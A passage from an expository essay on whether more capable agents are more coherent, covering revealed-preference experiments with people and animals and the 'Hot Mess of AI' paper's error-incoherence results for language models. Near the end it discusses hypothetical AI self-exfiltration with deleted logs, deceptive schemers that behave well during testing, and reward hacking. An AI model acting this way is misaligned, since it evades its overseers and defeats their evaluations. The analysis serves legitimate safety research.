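Sohl-Dickstein concluded that a superhuman AI is unlikely to pursue a wrong goal with superhuman effectiveness. He also thought that incoherence would be a less surprising failure, because developers would see it at every stage. A very coherent AI with slightly wrong goals might seem cooperative until those goals conflicted with human interests.

RobertM argues in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the survey's interesting finding, if it has one, is that coherence as the raters understood it has nothing to do with an agent's ability to harm others. He refers readers to an earlier comment on the survey, which retells Sohl-Dickstein's argument from an amoeba's point of view. The amoebas observe that smarter creatures are messier and conclude that humans are too much of a mess to be likely to pursue any goal that threatens amoebas, but then someone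 pours bleach down the drain. The commenter adds that the US Congress ranked near the bottom for coherence but still passes laws that bind, and often harm, both Sohl-Dickstein and the commenter.

The amoeba argument shows that a fall in coherence has to be weighed against the accompanying rise in power, not that coherence makes no difference to harm. The rankings can't be used for this because they give only an order. An agent ranked ten places higher in intelligence might be slightly more capable or a million times more capable. Sohl-Dickstein accepts that agents may become less coherent and more effective at the same time, which is why his formula multiplies capability by the fraction of it applied coherently.

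The rankings are even weaker evidence about error-incoherence. In a footnote to the 2023 post, Sohl-Dickstein restated his hypothesis as a prediction that variance rather than bias would account for most of a superintelligent AI's departures from what people want. Hägele and colleagues later presented the survey alongside experiments on language models, reversing the coherence rankings and calling the result error-incoherence. But no rater had compared repeated attempts at the same task, and none of the three questions was about how errors divide between variance and bias. Someone who calls Congress a mess may be thinking of its opposing parties, its changing majorities or its unfinished bills. RobertM called it unserious to present the survey as a separate line of evidence, and on this point I think he is right.

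The survey shows something about how people use the word "coherence". The scientists who ranked things by coherence tended to put simple things first, but they disagreed a lot about the order. Sohl-Dickstein calls his survey a pilot and its results suggestive, noting that the group was small and had similar backgrounds. The survey can't establish that a crow's preferences are less consistent than a sea anemone's, or that a large organisation wastes more of its abilities than a small one.

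### Better versions of the survey

Sohl-Dickstein proposed several improvements, of which varying the definition would be the most useful for separating the kinds of coherence. One group of raters might see only the question about a single utility function, and another only the question about self-undermining behaviour. If coherence fell with intelligence in the first group's rankings but not the second's, the original trend would probably reflect the simplicity of goals. He also suggested recruiting a broader group of raters, adding more entities, and publishing the hypotheses and statistical tests in advance. Raters could also judge other attributes, such as how much damage an entity can do, which would test RobertM's claim about harm.

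He would also replace the sorting task with questions about pairs, such as whether an ostrich or an ant is smarter. Sorting 60 entities takes a long time and implicitly settles 1,770 pairs. With separate questions, each rater could answer as few as they liked and stick to entities they knew about. The answers would give each entity an Elo score, the kind of rating that chess players have. On the usual chess scale, if one entity's score is d points higher than another's, the expected share of raters who prefer it is

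1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A lead of 200 points would therefore mean that about 76 per cent of raters considered the higher-scoring entity smarter, or more coherent, whereas a lead of ten places in a sorted list doesn't correspond to any fixed percentage of raters.

He thinks it would be better still to replace opinions with measurements. For intelligence, researchers could take a model's parameter count or the computing power used to train it, an animal's brain size relative to what its body size would predict, and a person's IQ. Coherence is harder to measure. For models, he suggests testing whether performance holds up under small changes to the task or a different random seed. For living things and organisations, he suggests choosing a scarce resource, such as food, time or money, and measuring what fraction goes to activities that don't directly serve survival and reproduction or, for an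 organisation, its mission.

That fraction depends on what counts as serving the mission. Suppose the mosquito-net charity has 1,000 staff hours a week and spends 600 on delivering nets, 300 on raising money and 100 on internal disputes. It is 10 per cent incoherent if fundraising serves the mission and 40 per cent if it doesn't. Sohl-Dickstein mentions the fundraising problem, along with similar doubts about animals' play and courtship displays, and recommends checking whether the results change with how such activities are counted.

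His proposed measures also concern different properties. A model that performs equally well after small changes has something close to cross-sample consistency, while an organisation that spends nearly everything on its mission is highly goal-directed. Researchers could use both measures, but a model's score on one would not be comparable to an organisation's score on the other.

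## Choice experiments with people and animals

The 2023 survey recorded a few scientists' impressions of how coherent people and animals are. Economists and biologists have also offered people and animals real choices and checked whether those choices contradict one another. These experiments mostly test preference coherence, and the economists' version is the most exact.

### From shopping baskets to a score

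Suppose a shopper spends £10 on apples and bread on each of two days. The numbers are ten times those in an example from *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (Echenique, 2021).

| | Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | What she buys for £10 | What the other day's basket would cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 50p | £1 | 4 apples and 8 loaves | £5 |
| Tuesday | £1 | 50p | 10 apples | £8 |

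On Monday a shopper with £10 chose a mixed basket of food. She could have bought ten apples for £5 and spent the other £5 on more food, so her choice suggests that she prefers the mixed basket. On Tuesday she could have bought the same basket for £8, but she chose the ten apples. No utility function that rises with the amount of food fits both choices.

Economists say that a chosen basket is directly revealed preferred to every other basket that would have cost no more at the time. These comparisons can form chains, in which A is revealed preferred to B and B to C. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) says that if a chain leads from A to C, the agent must never choose C when A would have cost less. The economist Sydney Afriat showed that a finite set of choices satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous utility function that always rises with more of the goods fits all of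 them. Polisson and Quah (2024) prove this theorem again in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*.

The theorem has to assume that more is better, because otherwise a function that gave every basket the same number would fit any choices. It also treats the baskets themselves as the outcomes, so an observer can't explain away the shopper's inconsistent choices by saying she especially likes apples on Tuesdays. Shah's construction used that kind of explanation to make the twitching robot consistent.

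Few people pass such a test perfectly when they make many choices, so economists measure how far they fall short. The usual measure is Afriat's critical cost efficiency index. To compute it, we count a choice as evidence against another basket only if that basket would have cost at most a fraction e of what the agent spent. We then lower e from 1 until the last contradiction disappears. The shopper's Monday choice stops counting once e falls below 5/10, and her Tuesday choice stops counting once it falls below 8/10. Losing either one removes the contradiction, so

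index = the larger of 5/10 and 8/10 = 0.8.

An agent whose choices never conflict scores 1.

### Who is more consistent

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, applied the index to 1,182 Dutch adults from an online panel meant to represent the Dutch-speaking population. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided points between two accounts by clicking on a line whose slope set the exchange rate between them. Only one account would pay out, and each was equally likely to be the one. At the end, the computer picked one round at random and paid 25 cents for each point in that round's winning account, so participants had a reason to take every round seriously.

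In the 2013 working-paper version, the average score was 0.881. The differences between groups were small, though many were statistically significant. Each figure below holds the other characteristics constant.

| Group | Compared with | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Vocational college or university | Primary or lower secondary education | +0.026 |
| Household income of €5,000 a month or more | Under €2,500 | +0.033 |
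| Aged 50 to 64 | Under 35 | −0.052 |
| Aged 65 or over | Under 35 | −0.051 |
| Women | Men | −0.024 |

Together, the characteristics explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in scores. A single survey also can't show whether people become less consistent as they age or whether the older generation was always less consistent.

The link between consistency and wealth is more striking. Choi's team found that, among people who managed their household's money and had similar income, education and occupation, a consistency score one standard deviation higher went with 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth. The link hardly changed when the team also allowed for attitudes to risk and conscientiousness. They take this as evidence of a general decision-making skill, though they did not test whether making people more consistent would make them richer.

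Wealth is a poor measure of capability, since people can inherit it. For 467 participants, the study also had a more direct measure, the Cognitive Reflection Test, which has three questions with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The correlation between scores on this test and consistency was 0.193, so differences in one account for about 4 per cent of the variation in the other.

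### What the index measures

Someone can score high and still choose badly. A participant who always put every point into the blue account would score 1, even though blue was often more expensive and no more likely to pay. To catch such cases, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each decision, with the accounts swapped, and scored the real and mirrored choices together, which lowered the average to 0.733. GARP also doesn't require expected utility, so someone can score 1 and still violate the independence axiom.

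Many studies describe a score of 0.8 as wasting 20 per cent of one's income. Echenique objects that nobody has said what the agent could have got for less. No utility function fits her choices, so it can't be the utility they maximise. If it is the baskets themselves, the shopper should have bought each basket on the other day, paying £13 for both instead of £20, a saving of 35 per cent rather than 20.

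Polisson and Quah offer a more careful reading of the index. Whatever well-behaved utility function we give the shopper, she could have reached the same utility for almost 20 per cent less on at least one of the two days. But there is some such function for which she could have saved no more than about 20 per cent on either day. Echenique accepts and recommends this wording, but still doubts that the index can rank people.

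In one of his examples, Alice and Bob each switch between the same two sets of tastes. Alice follows one set in nine periods out of ten, while Bob switches every period. Both score 0.8, even though Alice's preferences are much more stable, because the index measures how severe the contradictions are, not how often they occur. This makes it a poor measure of goal stability, and a researcher who wants to know how often an agent contradicts itself also has to count the violations.

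### Children, students and economists

Harbaugh, Krause and Berry reported both measures in *GARP for Kids* (2001). They gave schoolchildren and undergraduates in Oregon 11 short lists of options. Each option was a combination of bags of potato chips and boxes of juice. Participants circled their favourite on each list and received their choice from one of the lists. The researchers also simulated participants who chose at random.

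| Group | Average violations, out of 11 | Average index | Share with no violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 children aged about 7 | 4.3 | 0.93 | 26% |
| 42 children aged about 11 | 2.1 | 0.96 | 62% |
| 55 undergraduates aged about 21 | 2.0 | 0.94 | 65% |
| Random choice, weighted by how popular each option was | 8.3 | 0.75 | 2% |

Consistency improved between ages 7 and 11, but the undergraduates were no more consistent than the 11-year-olds, even though they had presumably done better at school than the average child. The number of violations halved over those four years, but the index hardly changed. A harder test might have shown a difference between the 11-year-olds and the undergraduates.

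The researchers had mathematics scores for 37 of the 11-year-olds. Children with better scores committed fewer violations, but the relationship was not statistically significant. A sample of 37 is too small to rule out a moderate effect, so the result is only weak evidence that mathematical ability makes no difference.

The team had first tried the test on graduate students and faculty in economics. Most of them picked the most extreme option on each list because they knew this would guarantee a consistent record. They said afterwards that they cared more about avoiding an embarrassing contradiction than about getting the snacks they liked. An agent that knows what the test is for can therefore get a perfect score without revealing its preferences. This could matter for language models too, since *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) applies the same index to a model's choices.

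### Biases that clever people share

*On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (Stanovich and West, 2008) reports seven studies in which many biases were unrelated to cognitive ability. One was the conjunction effect, a failure of probabilistic coherence in which people judge "rain and strong wind" more likely than "rain". Framing effects, where people choose differently when the same options are described differently, and certainty effects like the one in the Allais paradox were also unrelated to ability. Both are failures of preference coherence.

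However, Stanovich and West also found several biases that more able people tended to avoid:

- Denominator neglect, such as preferring 8 winning tickets in 100 to 1 in 10 because 8 is more than 1.
- Probability matching. If a card is red 70 per cent of the time, someone who guesses red 70 per cent of the time will be right in only 58 per cent of cases (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Always guessing red would be right in 70 per cent.
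- Belief bias, which is judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable.
- Matching bias, which is testing a rule by checking only the things that the rule mentions.

The design of the experiments probably explains part of this difference. According to the British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*, framing and conjunction effects are largely independent of intelligence in between-subjects designs, where each person sees only one version of the problem. One group might read that 90 per cent of patients survive an operation, and another that 10 per cent die. Even a very able participant then has no chance to notice that the two descriptions are equivalent. Someone who saw both might notice, and intelligence could well help with that.

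Most of these participants were university students, whose abilities vary less than those of the general population, and this narrow range makes any correlation with ability look smaller. *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne et al., 2021) cites several studies in which scores on rationality tests rose with fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems by reasoning. The results are compatible if ability helps people correct inconsistencies they can see but does little to stop them from being swayed.

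### Ants that contradict themselves and colonies that don't

Biologists often test consistency with a decoy, an option that is clearly worse than one of the others. Suppose buyers can't decide between a cheap camera and a good one. If the shop adds a third camera that is slightly worse than the good one and costs more, some of them will choose the good one. An agent that gave each camera a fixed value wouldn't be swayed by the third one, because adding it doesn't change the other two.

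Colonies of *Temnothorax* ants face a similar choice when they move to a new nest. Susan Edwards and Stephen Pratt offered 26 colonies two nests, A and B, and the colonies divided about equally between them. Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* reports that adding decoys, such as a nest that was like B but too bright inside, made no difference to the colonies' choices.

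In *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, Sasaki and Pratt (2011) then compared colonies with lone ants and found that the decoy changed the preferences of the lone ants but not of the colonies. A group can therefore be more consistent than its members, as these colonies were, or less consistent, as with the three managers whose orderly rankings produced a circular majority vote.

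This is probably because the ants in a colony divide the work. A lone ant has to visit every nest itself, so it can compare them, and the decoy can affect the comparison. In a colony, each ant assesses only a few sites (Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik, 2018, *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*). *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* describes a simple model in which an ant either accepts a nest and recruits others to it, or rejects it and keeps looking.

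This protects the colony because scouts that have each seen only one nest can't be swayed by the contrast between nests. Suppose 90 scouts each visit one nest at random, and accept A or B 60 per cent of the time. With only those two nests, each gets 27 supporters on average. If there is also a decoy that scouts accept only 20 per cent of the time, A and B get 18 supporters each and the decoy gets 6, so A and B are still level.

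Sasaki, Granovskiy and colleagues (2013), in *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult*, found that colonies beat lone ants when two nests were hard to tell apart, but lone ants did better when the difference was obvious. According to *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback*, the colonies' immunity also holds only in some situations. Human groups may not gain consistency in the same way, because committee members usually discuss all the options together.

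### Slime moulds, worms and the comparison between species

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell with no neurons. Reid (2023), in *Thoughts from the forest floor*, describes how it found the shortest route through a maze by withdrawing from the dead ends and the longer paths. But *Decision-making without a brain* recounts experiments by Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman which found that its preference between two foods can change when a third becomes available. People, starlings, honeybees and grey jays make the same kind of inconsistent choices.

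*Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports that the choices of the nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, also violate transitivity, and that adding an option can change its preference between the others. The paper traces these failures to interactions within single sensory neurons. This bears on the suggestion in the LessWrong thread that a nematode may be more coherent than a human. The worm may well have fewer conflicting projects, which would make it more goal-directed or integrated, but its simple nervous system doesn't make its preferences consistent.

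Among people, measured consistency rises a little with ability. It improves during childhood and is slightly higher among educated adults and those who do well on reasoning tests, but many biases hardly vary with intelligence. Across species, the experiments show no clear trend, and decoys and extra options can sway the choices of slime moulds, birds and university students.

They can't establish that there is no trend, however, because researchers have given different species different tests. Even two groups of people are hard to compare. The Oregon 7-year-olds averaged 0.93 on the index and the Dutch adults 0.881, but the children chose from 11 short lists of snacks while the adults divided points along 25 lines. Most animal experiments test whether a species ever makes a certain mistake, not how often it does so or how much it loses as a result. An animal's hunger may also change between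 trials, so choices that look contradictory may reflect a change in what it needs.

The tests also differ in how many chances they give an agent to contradict itself. In a typical experiment, a rat or pigeon earns food by pressing a lever. The experimenter then requires more presses for one food, adjusts the total number of presses so that the animal could still get its old diet, and checks whether it takes less of the food that now requires more presses. Harbaugh and colleagues report that 87 per cent of rats and 81 per cent of pigeons did, but they consider this test much less rigorous than those on people. A rat tested before and after the change makes only one pair of choices that could conflict, whereas the 25 decisions of a Dutch participant contain 300 pairs.

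## Experiments that sample a model's answers many times

Researchers can repeat a test on a language model many times without the model changing between attempts, as an animal does when it gets hungrier. Hägele and colleagues did this for *The Hot Mess of AI*, the paper behind the LessWrong argument, which they presented in 2026 at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. They asked whether capable models mostly err in the same direction every time or give results that vary between attempts.

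### How the error splits

Suppose someone who weighs 70 kg steps on a bathroom scale twice and reads 71 kg and then 73 kg. The readings average 72, so the scale has a bias of 2, and each reading is 1 away from the average, so the variance is 1. The average squared error is (1² + 3²)/2 = 5, which is the square of the bias plus the variance. In general,

error = bias² + variance,

and Hägele and colleagues define

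error-incoherence = variance / error.

The scale's error-incoherence is 1/5, or 20 per cent. A value of 0 means every attempt has the same error, and a value of 1 means the attempts are right on average and all the error is scatter. For a set of questions, the team adds up the variances and divides by the sum of the errors, so questions with large errors count for more.

Statisticians usually apply this split to a training method, by training a model several times and measuring how much the results differ. Hägele and colleagues instead kept each trained model fixed and varied the random sampling of its answers. On multiple-choice tests, they also varied the example questions they showed the model first. Ten sets of examples with three attempts each gave 30 answers per question, the minimum for nearly all their experiments. When they drew 100 answers per question from one model, the estimates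 for the whole test stabilized at about 30 answers per question, though estimates for a single question might need more.

A multiple-choice answer is a letter, so the team needed a way to measure how far it is from the right one. They asked the leading models for a probability for each option, so that answers could reflect uncertainty. They measured distance mainly with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. As a check, they also used the Brier score, the squared error applied to probabilities.

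The Brier and KL measures often give similar results. Suppose a question has two options, and a model gives the right one a probability of 90 per cent on one attempt and 40 per cent on the next. Under the Brier measure, the error is 0.37 and the variance is 0.125, so error-incoherence is 34 per cent. The KL measure averages the two attempts by taking their geometric mean and rescaling it so that the probabilities add up to 1, which gives the right option a probability of 71 per cent. The error is then 0.51 and the variance is 0.17, so error-incoherence is 33 per cent.

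### When an answer is simply right or wrong

The ratio behaves oddly when each attempt either succeeds or fails. Score a success as 1 and a failure as 0, with 1 as the target, and let p be the success rate on one question. Each failure has a squared error of 1, so

error = 1 − p,
bias² = (1 − p)²,
variance = p(1 − p),

and error-incoherence is p(1 − p)/(1 − p) = p.

On a single question, then, error-incoherence equals the success rate. If a model improves from 20 to 90 per cent, its error-incoherence rises from 0.2 to 0.9, even though its variance falls from 0.16 to 0.09. The ratio rises because the bias falls even faster than the variance.

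Over many questions, the ratio is the average success rate, with each question weighted by how often the model fails it. An improvement can therefore raise or lower the ratio, depending on which questions the model gets better at. In this example, each model answers the same ten questions many times.

| Model | Success rates | Overall success | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% on two questions, 50% on eight | 40% | 33% |
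| Better at the questions it half knew | 0% on two questions, 90% on eight | 72% | 26% |
| Better at the questions it always failed | 50% on all ten | 50% | 50% |

Both improved models are more capable than the original. One has lower error-incoherence because most of its remaining failures are on two questions it always gets wrong. The other has higher error-incoherence because it now sometimes answers those two questions correctly.

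This arithmetic applies to the paper's squared-error measures. It fits the coding test exactly, because each check on the model's code either passes or fails. It also fits the Brier score when a model puts all its probability on one option and its wrong answers are all the same. If the wrong answers are spread evenly over three options, the Brier ratio is 1/3 + 2p/3, which still rises with the success rate p.

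The KL measure, which the team used for its main multiple-choice results, depends differently on the success rate p. If a model always puts all its probability on one of two options, the KL ratio is roughly p/(1 − p) when p is below a half, and close to 1 when p is above a half. If the model spreads its probability over the options, p alone doesn't determine the ratio.

### The tasks and the models

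The team needed tasks with a clear target, because bias has no meaning without one.

| Task | What the model does | Target |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Answers hard multiple-choice questions in science | The correct option |
| MMLU | Answers multiple-choice questions on general knowledge | The correct option |
| SWE-bench | Repairs faults in real software by running commands | Code that passes every unit test (a small automatic check) |
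| Model-written evaluations | Answers questions about matters such as being switched off or given new goals | The answer labelled as safe |
| Synthetic optimiser | Takes small steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical function | The lowest point |

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family in sizes up to 32 billion parameters. All of these are reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The team writes in its blog post that these were frontier models when it did the research, in the summer of 2025. To compare models of different sizes, it also tested the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, which reason at length only when a prompt tells them to. The paper also reprints the 2023 survey.

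### Longer attempts have less consistent errors

The team sorted the questions by the average length of a model's reasoning and divided them into equal groups. Error-incoherence was higher in the groups with longer reasoning. On SWE-bench, it rose with the number of actions the model took. It rose most steeply for o3-mini, which also started from the lowest level.

For safety questions without fixed options, the team used another model to turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how widely the answers scattered. This scatter also generally grew with the length of the reasoning. When the team repeatedly asked Sonnet 4 one multiple-choice question about being disconnected, its answer switched between two options on nearly every attempt, but the team chose that example because its variance was among the highest in the data.

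These results don't show that longer reasoning causes the inconsistency, because models reason longer about hard questions and get more of them wrong. A commenter in the thread on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* called the result obvious, since harder tasks produce more mistakes but give a model no new reason to pursue a wrong goal consistently. The result isn't quite obvious, because a hard question can also get the same wrong answer every time, as the bat-and-ball question does from many people.

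The arithmetic for single questions doesn't explain the trend either. Success rates fall as the reasoning gets longer, and by that arithmetic alone error-incoherence would fall too. But the mix of questions could explain it. Suppose a model reasons briefly on questions where it consistently gives the same answer, right or wrong, and at length on questions where its answers vary and are only sometimes right. Its errors would then be more inconsistent when its reasoning is longer.

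To separate length from difficulty, Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at that question's median reasoning length. The two groups had similar accuracy, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the group with longer reasoning. They found the same result on SWE-bench when they split the attempts by number of actions.

Two groups of attempts can have the same accuracy but different error-incoherence if their failures are spread differently across the questions. Suppose a model's short and long attempts both get 70 per cent of answers right on the same ten questions. If the short attempts always fail the same three questions, their error-incoherence is 0. If the long attempts fail each question 30 per cent of the time, their error-incoherence is 0.7 by the squared-error measure.

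One critic on LessWrong suggested as an explanation that a long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the options than a short one can, whichever model is answering. Suppose only option B has a short plausible argument, but B, C and D each have a long one. Nearly all short attempts will then end at B, while long attempts will end at B, C or D. Different models tended to reason at length about the same questions, which fits this explanation but would also happen if the questions were hard.

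The critic accepts the correlation but not the conclusion that reasoning longer makes models less consistent. One experiment in the paper comes closer to testing cause and effect by varying the reasoning budget, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it answers. Larger budgets improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. If length itself caused the inconsistency, larger budgets should have raised it. A long attempt is therefore more likely a sign that the model is unsure, although a larger budget may also change how the model reasons.

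Hägele and colleagues suspect that models with larger budgets do more to catch their own mistakes. To look for evidence, they counted how often "Wait" appeared in the Qwen3 models' reasoning, since the word often marks a second thought. On GPQA, its frequency had no clear relation to error-incoherence. On MMLU, error-incoherence was higher where the word was more frequent, which may mean the models were reviewing their work too cautiously.

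### Averaging several answers

A more reliable way to reduce error-incoherence is to average several answers to the same question. If the answers are independent, the average of E answers has the same bias as a single answer and 1/E of its variance. For example, if a model has a squared bias of 0.1 and a variance of 0.3, averaging three answers reduces the variance to 0.1 and leaves the squared bias at 0.1.

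| Answers averaged | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 75% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.075 | 43% |
| 32 | 0.1 | 0.009 | 9% |

An experiment tested this with 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question, in groups of up to 32. The variance fell as 1/E, as the theory predicts, and the bias stayed the same. More computing power alone made the same model more accurate and its errors more consistent.

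But averaging works only if the attempts can be kept separate until the end. Someone can ask 32 copies of a model for a diagnosis and average their answers, but once an agent has deleted the wrong folder, averaging with 31 attempts that left the folder alone won't restore it. Hägele and colleagues expect other kinds of error correction to help in a similar way, but they haven't tested any on agents that act in the world.

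### Larger models

The effect of model size is less clear. The team tested the Qwen3 family on MMLU questions, grouped by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group. Error-incoherence fell with model size on the easy questions but stayed flat or rose on the hardest ones, though the team describes the trend on the hardest questions as noisy.

Bias fell with model size at a similar rate in all the groups, but variance fell much more slowly on the hardest questions. Error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, can rise with size even as answers become more accurate and less scattered. For example, if squared bias falls from 0.4 to 0.1 and variance from 0.2 to 0.1, total error falls from 0.6 to 0.2, but error-incoherence rises from 33 to 50 per cent.

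The ten-question example suggests how such a pattern could arise. On the hardest questions, a small model may fail nearly every time while a larger one sometimes succeeds, which pushes the ratio up. On easy questions, most of the larger model's remaining failures may be on questions it always gets wrong, which pushes the ratio down. Some of those questions may be mislabelled. The team assumed for simplicity that none were, so a model that always gives the true answer to a mislabelled question appears to have a pure bias. Because the MMLU results use the KL measure, the example can't be used to predict their size. But the team has released its data, so someone could check how each question's success rate changes between the smallest and the largest model.

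The same pattern held for Qwen3 on GPQA, and Gemma 3 showed similar trends. On the hardest MMLU questions, Llama 3 was the exception to the upward trend. Overall, reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did. Qwen3 models of different sizes had almost the same error-incoherence when their reasoning was equally long, though the larger ones made fewer mistakes.

Hägele and colleagues wrote in their abstract that larger, more capable models were more incoherent "in several settings". RobertM considers this technically true but selective, because error-incoherence stayed the same or fell with size in most of the experiments. He points out that for Gemma 3 it fell in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest. He thinks the rises for Qwen3 look like noise.

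Sohl-Dickstein replied that the answer depends on how one weighs the experiments, and that two of the paper's three settings show a robust link between intelligence and incoherent errors. But one of those two is the survey of people's opinions, and the other is the synthetic optimiser, for which the team built its own small models. In a heading in its blog post, the team describes the relationship as inconsistent, which is more accurate for the language models themselves.

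### The synthetic optimiser

The synthetic experiment is the clearest case of error-incoherence rising with size. Hägele and colleagues chose a function of four variables shaped like a long, narrow valley. They wrote a program that walks downhill in steps of a fixed length and recorded 20,000 of its walks. They trained models with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to predict the program's next step from its current position. They then let each model take 2,048 steps of its own from each of 4,096 starting points and measured how far it ended up from the bottom of the valley.

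Larger models ended up closer to the bottom, but they reduced their bias much faster than their variance. The team concluded that the models learn the correct objective before they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps. A commenter who defended the paper considered this its key result but left open how strong the evidence is.

Variance means something slightly different here than in the other experiments. The models always chose the most probable next symbol, so a model that started twice from the same point would take exactly the same path, and the scatter must come from the different starting points. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a model does the same thing when it runs the same task again.

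Some of the smaller models also stopped making progress after they lost the correct path, which kept their variance down. RobertM objects that bias caused by a lack of ability differs from bias caused by a propensity to do something else, and that the small models plainly weren't misaligned in the second sense. The training also contained only perfect demonstrations of one goal, so the models had little opportunity to learn another.

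### Three kinds of failure under one number

The LessWrong post that criticises the paper for combining three kinds of failure describes them like this:

- The agent loses track of something it read earlier. For example, it reads that a database is in use, works on other things for hours, and then deletes the database.
- The agent never looks for information it needs. It could have checked whether the database was in use, but it didn't.
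- The agent knows the database is in use and deletes it anyway, because training has given it the wrong priorities.

The post proposes testing failed runs by restoring the forgotten information just before the harmful action. If the agent then acts correctly, it had lost track of that information. In the remaining cases, researchers would also give the agent an explicit way to ask for more information. If it still fails after both changes, its priorities are probably wrong. The post predicts that lost information causes most of the inconsistency, and that this explains why error-incoherence rises in long tasks.

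This would be a useful experiment, but no one has reported running it on the paper's failures, and the prediction is a guess based largely on experience with coding agents. The three kinds of failure also aren't all variance. An agent that never checks whether a database is in use, or that has the wrong priorities, will probably make the same mistake every time, which would mostly show up as bias. The explanation also fits long coding tasks better than multiple-choice tests, where the question is short enough for the model to keep track of all of it.

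### The revised wording

Sohl-Dickstein, who proposed the name "cross-sample error-consistency", also conceded to RobertM that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligent AI. He took responsibility for the blog post, which he said the team had put together much more hastily than the paper. The team then changed several of the post's claims. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* quotes the original wording at length.

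| Subject | Original blog post | Revised blog post |
|---|---|---|
| Future accidents | "Our results are evidence" | "Our results are a piece of evidence" |
| Long tasks | "Variance dominates on complex tasks" | "Errors are variance dominated on long tasks" |
| Model size | "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence" | "Scale doesn't imply errors will be more coherent" |
| Last of the four implications | Incoherent AI can still be dangerous | The method needs clear targets, so it can't measure much about open-ended or hidden goals |

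The changes, including those to the abstract, make it clearer that the results are about errors. The abstract on the conference page describes the models as becoming more incoherent the longer they reason and act, whereas the revised abstract describes their failures this way. The team adopted "error-incoherence" in much of the paper but kept "incoherence" elsewhere. It didn't withdraw its inference about what future failures will look like.

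### Accidents or misaligned goals

That inference starts from the finding that errors are less consistent on longer tasks. People will give AI systems longer tasks as the systems become more capable, so the team expects future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal that nobody trained for. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

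However, an agent that varies between attempts can still have a purpose, like the noisy maximiser, and even its failures can serve one. Suppose an agent does its job properly in 97 runs out of 100, and in the other three it carries out the same careful plan to copy itself to an outside computer. If we score each run as a success or a failure, its error-incoherence is 97 per cent, almost the highest possible value. An agent that failed three times in three random ways would get the same value, though the copying agent would be far more worrying.

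Sohl-Dickstein's reply to RobertM shows how the team interprets such a number. He thinks a model with high variance and very low bias would be in a much better position, because any unintended goal it pursued would not be consistent across runs or over time. This is right about comparisons between runs, but a single run can be enough to do serious harm, and the agent may pursue its goal consistently within that run.

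RobertM also says that the paper largely assumes away deceptive schemers, meaning systems that behave well under testing in order to pursue other goals later. Sohl-Dickstein disagrees, because a schemer consistently brings about an outcome that its developers don't want, and so is biased. That is correct by definition, but the experiments could detect the bias only if the schemer acted on its goal during the test. It would have no reason to do so on GPQA, so the researchers would see only its honest mistakes, which could be as scattered as another model's.

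The paper itself gives a reason to expect more consistent errors in some cases. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts:

bias = the model's average departure from its training objective + the training objective's departure from what the developers intended.

As a model improves, it should get closer to its training objective, so its variance and the first part of its bias should shrink. The second part won't shrink, because the model can't correct a badly chosen objective by pursuing it better. Suppose a company trains a customer-service agent to close as many complaints as possible. As the agent becomes more capable, it may get more reliable at closing complaints without solving them. The team believes its own tasks had no serious problem of this kind, and it recommends more research on badly specified goals and on reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in how developers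 score it. The team's prediction of accidents therefore applies only to goals that nobody trained for.

Extrapolating to much more capable systems is also uncertain. Sohl-Dickstein points out that trends measured in the errors of small models have often continued up to very large ones, and he trusts such trends more than thought experiments. This gives some support to extrapolating the trend with length, which appeared in every task. But the effect of size varied with the task, the difficulty and the model family, so there is no steady trend to extrapolate. The trend with length may not carry over directly either, since a task that takes a 2025 model thousands of uncertain steps might be routine for a later one. The commenter who defended the paper thought a well-calibrated version would call the results "extremely weak evidence" that much more capable AI will be more prone to confusion than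 to scheming.

Researchers would have to read the failed runs as well as count them to check whether the errors within a single transcript are related, which the paper didn't test. An agent that wanders from the power plant's controls to French poetry and then to a crossword makes unrelated errors. In the agent that copies itself, the unauthorised login, the copied files and the deleted logs all serve the same plan, even if the copying happens in only three runs out of a hundred.

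## Experiments on the preferences of language models

Preferences have no right answer, so researchers check whether a model's choices are consistent with one another, as economists do with shoppers. Studies from 2025 and 2026 disagree about whether more capable language models have more coherent preferences.

### Forced choices between outcomes

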